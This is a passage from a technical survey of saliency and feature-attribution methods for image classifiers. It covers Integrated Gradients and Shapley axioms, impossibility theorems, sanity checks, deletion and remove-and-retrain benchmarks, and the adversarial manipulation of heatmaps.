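| Symmetry | Two pixels get equal credit if swapping them never changes the score and their values match in both the image and the baseline | φᵢ(S) = φⱼ(S) |

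The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the saturation example showed. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation can violate it too. DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance.

### Why Integrated Gradients is complete

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the straight line from the baseline to the image. Let h(α) be the score at a fraction α of the way:

h(α) = S(x′ + α(x − x′))

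By the chain rule, the rate at which this score changes is the sum of each pixel's gradient times the distance that the pixel has to travel:

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives one pixel's attribution. The attributions therefore add up to the integral of h′, which is h(1) − h(0), or S(x) − S(x′).

The argument can fail if the line from the baseline to the input runs along a crease in the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Here x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the line, so the gradient doesn't exist at any point on it. The argument still holds if the line only crosses creases at isolated points.

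The proof of completeness doesn't require the path from the baseline to the image to be straight. Any reasonably smooth path gives a complete method, so completeness alone can't justify choosing Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight path.

### What the uniqueness theorems establish

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule for dividing a team's winnings satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity (a form of linearity). The theorem assumes we already know what every possible subteam would win. For an image, someone has to decide what the classifier's score is when some patches are absent, and the axioms don't determine this. In the earlier example of the boat and the water, two ways of filling in the hidden parts gave different credits because each defined a different game, with its own unique Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways agree in general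 only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

Sundararajan and colleagues made two similar claims for gradients, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

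*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traced the first error to a theorem borrowed from economics about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a class score can fall as a pixel gets brighter. Without the economic restrictions, the axioms also allow paths that overshoot and turn back.

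Such routes can give a negative credit to an input variable even when raising that variable never lowers the score. Suppose the score is x₁ × x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (0.5, 1). A route could raise x₁ to 1, then raise x₂ to 1, and then bring x₁ back down to 0.5. The first step adds no credit because x₂ is still 0, the second gives x₂ a credit of 1, and the third gives x₁ a credit of −0.5. The credits still add up to the correct total of 0.5.

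Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative credits when the score never falls on the way from the baseline to the image. The remaining methods are averages over routes that never turn back. This is still a large family, which includes Integrated Gradients, which uses one straight route, and Shapley values, which average over every route that switches one feature at a time.

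The second claim failed because symmetry only restricts cases in which two pixels have equal values. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different route in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that, among single routes that never turn back, the straight line is again the only option if another axiom is added. This axiom, affine scale invariance, requires an input's credit to stay the same when its units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

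Other sets of axioms also single out Integrated Gradients, and they show where it differs from Shapley values. For the score x₁² × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the credit in proportion to the powers, so x₁ gets ⅔ and x₂ gets ⅓. Shapley values give each ½, because the score is zero if either one is missing. Both methods can be "unique" because their symmetry axioms differ. Shapley's compares features only when they are fully on or off, while the Integrated Gradients version also considers every value in between.

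Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best. One of their axioms, proportionality, requires credit in proportion to each input's value whenever the score depends only on the inputs' sum. They admit that this seems more natural for investors sharing a profit than for explaining a model, so a uniqueness theorem that relies on it is less persuasive for model explanations.

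### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution from a complete and linear method doesn't justify the common inference that increasing the feature would increase the score.

A model with one input is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. One function rises steadily, while the other climbs to a peak and comes partway down:

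| | Steady function | Peaked function |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Score at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the input | 1 | −2 |

Completeness requires both attributions to be 1, since there is only one input. If both lines continue past 1, a small increase in the input raises the first score and lowers the second, and the attribution can't be used to predict which will happen.

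An attribution of zero also doesn't guarantee that the function is flat at the input. A third function could start at 1, fall gradually to 0.9 at x = 0.9, and then rise to 1 like the steady function. Its attribution is 1 − 1 = 0, but its slope at the input is 1.

Because of linearity, the problem also arises for images. If a score is a sum of functions that each depend on a single pixel, each pixel must get the credit it would get if its function were the whole score. Any of these functions can therefore be applied to one pixel of a large image.

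The theorem treats the user as choosing between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the image, after seeing only the attributions. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

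A coin toss scores 0.5 on both and already reaches this limit. The theorem has two conditions:

- The pixel can vary continuously around its value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that show either behaviour near the image and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere.

ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal how they behave.

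The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. It would distinguish the two functions in the table. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and the size limit depends on the model.

Querying the model directly also works. Suppose that the score can't change faster than L times the change in a pixel, and that the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Trying n random values never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least:

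1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

A defender of attribution can reply that this is the wrong question to ask about the method. Both functions in the table rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so an attribution of 1 is correct for both. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline and other assumptions. I think the reply is right about the definition, but people do ask the question that the defender calls wrong.

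Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. Under the theorem, that inference is not justified without further evidence about the model.

### Backpropagation rules that lose the class

Other proofs concern rules that replace the gradient with a modified signal. One such rule, guided backpropagation, produces sharp maps that hardly change with the class. To explain this, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the map is approximately the input image in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

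A random filter responds to an image patch only if it points at least slightly in the patch's direction, and the average of all such filters points in exactly that direction. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds these filters with only positive weights, and their sum resembles the patch. The plain gradient adds the same filters with random positive and negative weights, so their sum is noise.

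Small filters make this easy. If each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, roughly 1,000 filters at most are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The deconvnet behaves similarly only if the network has max-pooling, which fits the earlier finding that deconvnet maps lost recognisable structure without max-pooling.

The argument for trained networks is looser. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the reconstruction leaves out patches without those patterns. Nie and colleagues argue that the later layers of VGG-16 do little to make the map depend on the class. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", the plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

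Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different fault in LRP's αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. This version passes only positive shares of relevance, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. In an invented network with two units per layer, suppose each unit passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% to the other unit:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "husky" | Relevance for "shih-tzu" |
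|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

The two classes start with opposite relevance but soon have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix C = cγᵀ. For any starting relevance v, the result is Cv = (γᵀv)c, so the class can change the overall strength of the map but not its pattern.

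Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers measured how closely backward passes converge in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the passes from pairs of random relevance values and compared the directions of the results. The similarity, where 1 means identical directions, reached at least 0.99 for all the modified rules they tested except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT. The rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged even though it allows negative relevance. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative contributions influence each other, and it converged once the researchers removed that interaction.

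A common mixture, which uses the basic rule for the last layers and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers, helped only partly. On VGG-16, changing the class could then change the brightness of whole areas of the map, but not the details within them.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) views these maps more favourably. It treats them as pictures of the input information that the network used, not as scores for each pixel, and notes that they have helped people find spurious correlations. On this reading, they may still reveal a source tag in a horse photograph, but they remain a poor way to find out why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu".

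### Why methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered it. Most considered two explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none compared the raw values, because different methods use different scales.

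Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three shared features score 0.6. Explanations from six methods often disagreed across four datasets and eight models. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists answered questions about how to resolve a disagreement. In 86% of the answers, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

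Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods all do a version of the same thing. Each fits a linear model g to the network f around the image x:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the image, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the two models after that change. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in whether g has to match the network's outputs or its gradients:

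| Method | Changes to the image | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Very slight dimming | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Every degree of dimming, down to black | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |
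| LIME | Random masks, weighted towards the original | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

A straight line can't match a curved function everywhere. In the peaked example, a line through the input with the function's slope there, −2, is exact nearby but predicts a score of 3 at the baseline, where the true score is 0. A line with slope 1 is correct at both the baseline and the input but predicts 0.75 at the peak instead of 1.5. Han and colleagues generalise this into a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the network and the closest linear model.

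Two methods can therefore disagree and both be accurate for their own neighbourhoods. The theorem doesn't account for every disagreement, because Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT fall outside the framework, and a LIME map made from too few samples may be inaccurate.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical approach and trains models so that different attribution methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting methods, but agreement is weak evidence that the methods are accurate. The methods that give the same result in ReLU networks without biases are an example.

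### Rankings of correlated features

Retraining a model can also change an explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking matches the importance of the features in the model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
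- **Complete:** it places one feature of every pair above the other, which is a different meaning from completeness as an axiom.

When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce two equally good models, one relying more on the first feature and the other more on the second. A faithful ranking must reverse between the models, so it cannot be stable. Only calling the features tied avoids this conflict, and that makes the ranking incomplete. The researchers checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant.

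In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature rankings. Averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%, but left interchangeable features tied.

The result concerns overall rankings of features across retrained models, so it doesn't show that one network's heatmap is wrong. If one classifier recognizes a husky by its left ear and a retrained copy uses the right, their maps should differ. This becomes a problem when someone uses a map to learn about huskies, or about a disease, because another equally accurate network might have highlighted something else.

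Caraker and colleagues also say that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows completeness and linearity can't coexist. That description is wrong, since Integrated Gradients has both.

### From a class of models to one trained network

A proof that covers every network also covers trained ones, so the completeness of Integrated Gradients holds for them, apart from the crease problem and the error from using a finite number of steps. An impossibility theorem, by contrast, shows only that a method fails on some models in a class, and training might rarely produce those models.

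Bilodeau and colleagues proved an average result for the family of curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained images. They changed the values of a sample of pixels by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether increasing a value raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the change. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values predicted these results little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data but were also close to chance on images.

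*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation reveals about a model beyond its prediction. Common methods reveal nothing new if the model could be almost any function, but they become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. Accuracy on test images doesn't establish either property, so the user needs separate evidence.

The image experiment tested single pixels, which rarely have much effect on their own. People usually read a heatmap by region, and a map that can't predict the effect of one pixel might still identify an ear that the classification depends on.

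## Controlled experiments on what a map depends on

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so experimenters change one thing at a time and check whether the map behaves as a faithful map should. They have changed the network's weights, removed the highlighted pixels, and altered images by amounts too small to see. Each change has side effects, which explain much of the disagreement over the results.

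### Randomising weights and labels

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until no trained layer was left. They made a new map at each step and compared it with the original. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps.

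| Method | Map after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed, even with every layer random |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Still showed the object, but the signs no longer matched |

The result in the last row depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When they ignored the signs of the pixel values, much of the correlation remained, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps.

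The outline comes from the image. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, or by its difference from the baseline, as in this invented example:

| Pixel value | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradients have little in common, but a display that ignores signs would show the same map for both networks. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out the multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, the maps from randomised networks looked random from the third layer on, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half as high. They used only about ten images, but the arithmetic supports the result.

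In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels on small pictures of digits and clothes, then trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. The networks' accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed its shape, so a viewer could easily have mistaken either map for a sensible explanation.

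### When a similar map is the right answer

When an image shows one digit on an empty background, a random network's map and a correct map may both mark the digit because there is little else to highlight. Their similarity would then be weak evidence against the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks where the two maps should differ.

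One task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, placed in random positions. The label always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, never from a second group that included baboon. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but marked both objects for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

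The published evidence consists of example maps, and Yona and Greenfeld did not repeat the test with shuffled labels. Their network had also learned to ignore the whole second group, so the result shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights, but not that its map changes with the class. The proofs about backpropagation rules concern dependence on the class. Yona and Greenfeld argue only that the weight test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested can pass it.

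Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the randomisation itself. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can either, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark both before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are random. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the second group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

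In a ResNet, connections that skip a layer can carry the signal past it when its weights are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

Their other objection concerns structural similarity, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. It includes this factor, where σ²A and σ²B are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σAB is their covariance and C is a small constant:

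(2σAB + C) / (σ²A + σ²B + C)

Pure noise has no covariance with anything, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. Noisy methods, such as plain gradients, therefore get an excellent score whatever the network does. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check for whether randomisation has any effect, but not as a way to rank methods that pass.

These objections weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but trained lower layers can't explain why its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. The case against Integrated Gradients is weaker. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, who found that it passes the randomisation test when the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. The signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues measured agree with this.

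### Deletion and insertion curves

Other experiments keep the network fixed and change the pixels. A deletion curve records the class score as pixels are removed, starting with those the map ranks highest. An insertion curve records the score as pixels are restored to an empty image in the same order. The area under the curve summarises each test, and a good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

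The earlier husky classifier scores 0.9 with both ears visible, 0.8 with one and 0 with neither. Suppose the image has four patches: two ears, some sky and a wall. Map A ranks the ears first and second, while map B ranks one ear first and the other last.

| Share of patches removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
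| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

The deletion test separates the maps clearly, but the insertion test hardly does, because revealing one ear is enough for a high score. Two methods can therefore rank in a different order on the two tests even when neither test contains an error.

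Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-ranked squares with blurred copies. With both 8-pixel and 15-pixel squares, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This was almost the reverse of the weight test's results. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, but not guided backpropagation.

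### Remove and retrain

As Wang and colleagues note, it is hard to tell how much of a drop in score comes from the lost evidence and how much from the damage to the image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect of the damage can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information had survived even though the original network couldn't use it.

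Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), builds on this:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map found the useful pixels.

They trained five networks for each setting on three datasets. Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad was also no better than random. Two variants were much better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps.

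Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. If the same information appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. A map for the horse classifier that relied on a source tag could correctly mark the tag and still get a poor ROAR score, because the new network could learn to recognise the horse itself.

The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph without using any network to choose the pixels. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. Scattered pixels have remaining neighbours with nearly the same content, whereas a rectangle can remove the bird's whole head.

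Song and colleagues found that blurring heatmaps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. Blurring makes a heatmap's highlighted area more like a block, but it can't add information about the network because it uses only the map itself.

This complicates the good results for Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues did not test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that Grad-CAM was among the best methods in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, while Integrated Gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own InputIBA method until the researchers smoothed the InputIBA maps. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may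 therefore come from its coarse grid.

### Reading the class from the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another way ROAR can fail. For example, if a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can infer the side from the hole's position, and its high accuracy then gives the good map a bad score.

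They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask that marks the hole and x′ is the image after filling, then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the hole's shape. The third can cancel the second, but is zero if the hole is plainly visible in the filled image.

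Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone to test how much the masks' shapes reveal. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete photographs.

Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12, and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together.

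Eight methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when a constant colour replaced the removed pixels and 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling also moved Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad from worst to best among four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most important pixels were removed first. This reverses the earlier verdict on SmoothGrad, at least for CIFAR-10.

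Retraining no longer had much effect on the rankings, so ROAD omits it and takes less than 1% of the time needed with retraining. But all eight methods tested were versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, and two removal orders can agree even if both are biased. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### A test on breast scans

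The choice of filling still matters for current networks. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They replaced patches with values far outside the scans' range or with the darkest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's attention computation, so nothing has to replace it. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

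| Method | Extreme black | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With extreme black patches, the best method was barely better than a random order, probably because such patches disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, it was much better than a random order. The ranking of Grad-CAM and gradient rollout depended on the filling, but the differences were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. When only the first 30% of removals were counted, gradient rollout was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM, at 0.110 against 0.117.

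The class being explained had a larger effect. For a fair comparison with attention rollout, which ignores the class, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. They infer that part of gradient-based methods' advantage comes from using the class. But the averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, so the class may not account for the whole change.

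Poolpol and colleagues list patch size as another choice that can affect the result, but they did not vary it. Their network classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, and they are unsure whether the ranking would hold for a stronger network.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

The third design makes changes to the image that are too small for a person to see. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes that would alter the map as much as possible while keeping the label the same. They used 512 ImageNet photographs and changed each colour value by at most 8 levels. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the brightest part of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate than the plain gradient or DeepLIFT, but the changes still altered its maps.

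Even random changes of this size left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in place on average. The maps looked more alike than this percentage implies, because their overall shape stayed much the same.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could choose the new map in advance. Starting from an image x, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimises:

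‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ × ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the heatmap, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two aims. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and made another image's heatmap spell out a message that the heatmap had been manipulated. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The predicted label never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

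A score with two inputs is enough to show why this is possible. Let the score be the larger of the two, which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂):

| Inputs | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.99 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.99 and 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |

Changing each input by 0.01 moves all the importance from the first input to the second. The inputs that give a score of 1 form a line with a sharp corner, and the gradient is perpendicular to that line. A tiny step along the line past the corner therefore turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

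In a real network, the images with the same output form a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far a gradient map, scaled to length 1, can change between two points p and q on this surface:

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

Here λ is the surface's maximum curvature, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The bound applies to networks that replace the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version equal to log(1 + e^(βx))/β. As β increases, softplus gets closer to the ReLU and the bound gets weaker.

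Ghorbani and colleagues give a related explanation. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Each entry of Hδ adds up effects from all the pixels, so many invisible changes can have a large total effect. This fits their finding that the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than ImageNet photographs.

The main remedy is smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map with softplus and a β of about 1, but leave the prediction network unchanged. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images and made new attacks harder. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 times as many passes. In the two-input example, smoothing with β = 1 gives each input about half the importance in both rows. But the smoothed score is about 1.69 instead of 1, so the stable map explains a slightly different function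 from the one in use. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest rounding the inputs to fixed steps or training networks to be less sharply curved, but tested neither.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can also alter the network, retraining it to produce almost any map. Photographs are only a small fraction of possible pixel grids, and a network's outputs on them don't determine its slope in directions that lead away from photographs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every photograph. The scores x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ then agree on every photograph, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). All three scores rise at the same rate if both pixels rise together, as they would in a photograph.

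Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a fragile map can still be correct. Both gradients in the two-input table are correct, and the network is sensitive to different inputs at the two points. The danger is treating either map as a lasting fact about the object in the picture.

### The same method under different tests

| Method | Random weights | Pixel removal | Invisible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
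| Gradient | Map changes | Poor in ROAR and in the test by Binder and colleagues | Easy to manipulate |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Poor in both | Harder to manipulate, but possible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays on standard tasks, changes on the paired photographs | Poor in ROAR, good in the test by Binder and colleagues | Possible to manipulate |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Good in ROAR on CIFAR-10 and on the breast scans | Not in either study |

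Grad-CAM has the most consistent record, although blur may account for part of its ROAR result and neither study of invisible changes included it. Noise can explain much of the plain gradient's results. A noisy map looks different after any change to the network, which helps it in the weight test. Removing its scattered pixels lowers accuracy only a little, and a small change to the image scatters them differently.

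Useless maps can also do well on some of these tests. A fixed blob in the centre of every image would be impossible to manipulate, and might do fairly well at deletion because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Only the weight test would show that it is useless. Random noise would pass the weight test but do badly at deletion.

The results conflict most over guided backpropagation, and both may be right. Its maps mark outlines and textures that strongly activate the network. Removing these features from the image often damages the prediction, but the maps still show them when the network's weights are random. A deletion test on the predicted class can't show whether the maps for "shih-tzu" and "husky" would look the same, so Elisha and colleagues proposed contrastive scores.

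## Tests of whether the map falls in the right place

Location tests compare the heatmap with an object that a person has marked in the image. Because they change neither the image nor the network, they avoid the side effects of masking and retraining, but the comparison is fair only if the classifier used the object.

### Three ways to score a location

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. A method receives the name of an object in the photograph and makes a map for that class. If the highest point of the map lies on such an object, it counts as a hit:

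Accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The pointing game ignores everything except the peak. An energy-based version measures how much of the whole map falls on the object:

Energy score = sum of the map's values on the object / sum of its values over the image

A third score, intersection over union (IoU), compares the box that software draws around the part of the map above some threshold with the box that a person drew around the object. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of at least 0.5 usually counts as correct.

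The three scores can disagree. Suppose, as an invented example, that an object fills a 2 by 2 block in a 4 by 4 grid. Map A has a value of 4 in one object cell, 0 in the other three, and 0.5 in each of the 12 background cells. Map B has 2 in all four object cells, 3 in one background cell beside them, and 0 elsewhere. The threshold is half of each map's highest value:

| Map | Pointing game | Energy score | IoU |
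|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hit | 0.40 | 0.25 (wrong) |
| B | Miss | 0.73 | 0.67 (correct) |

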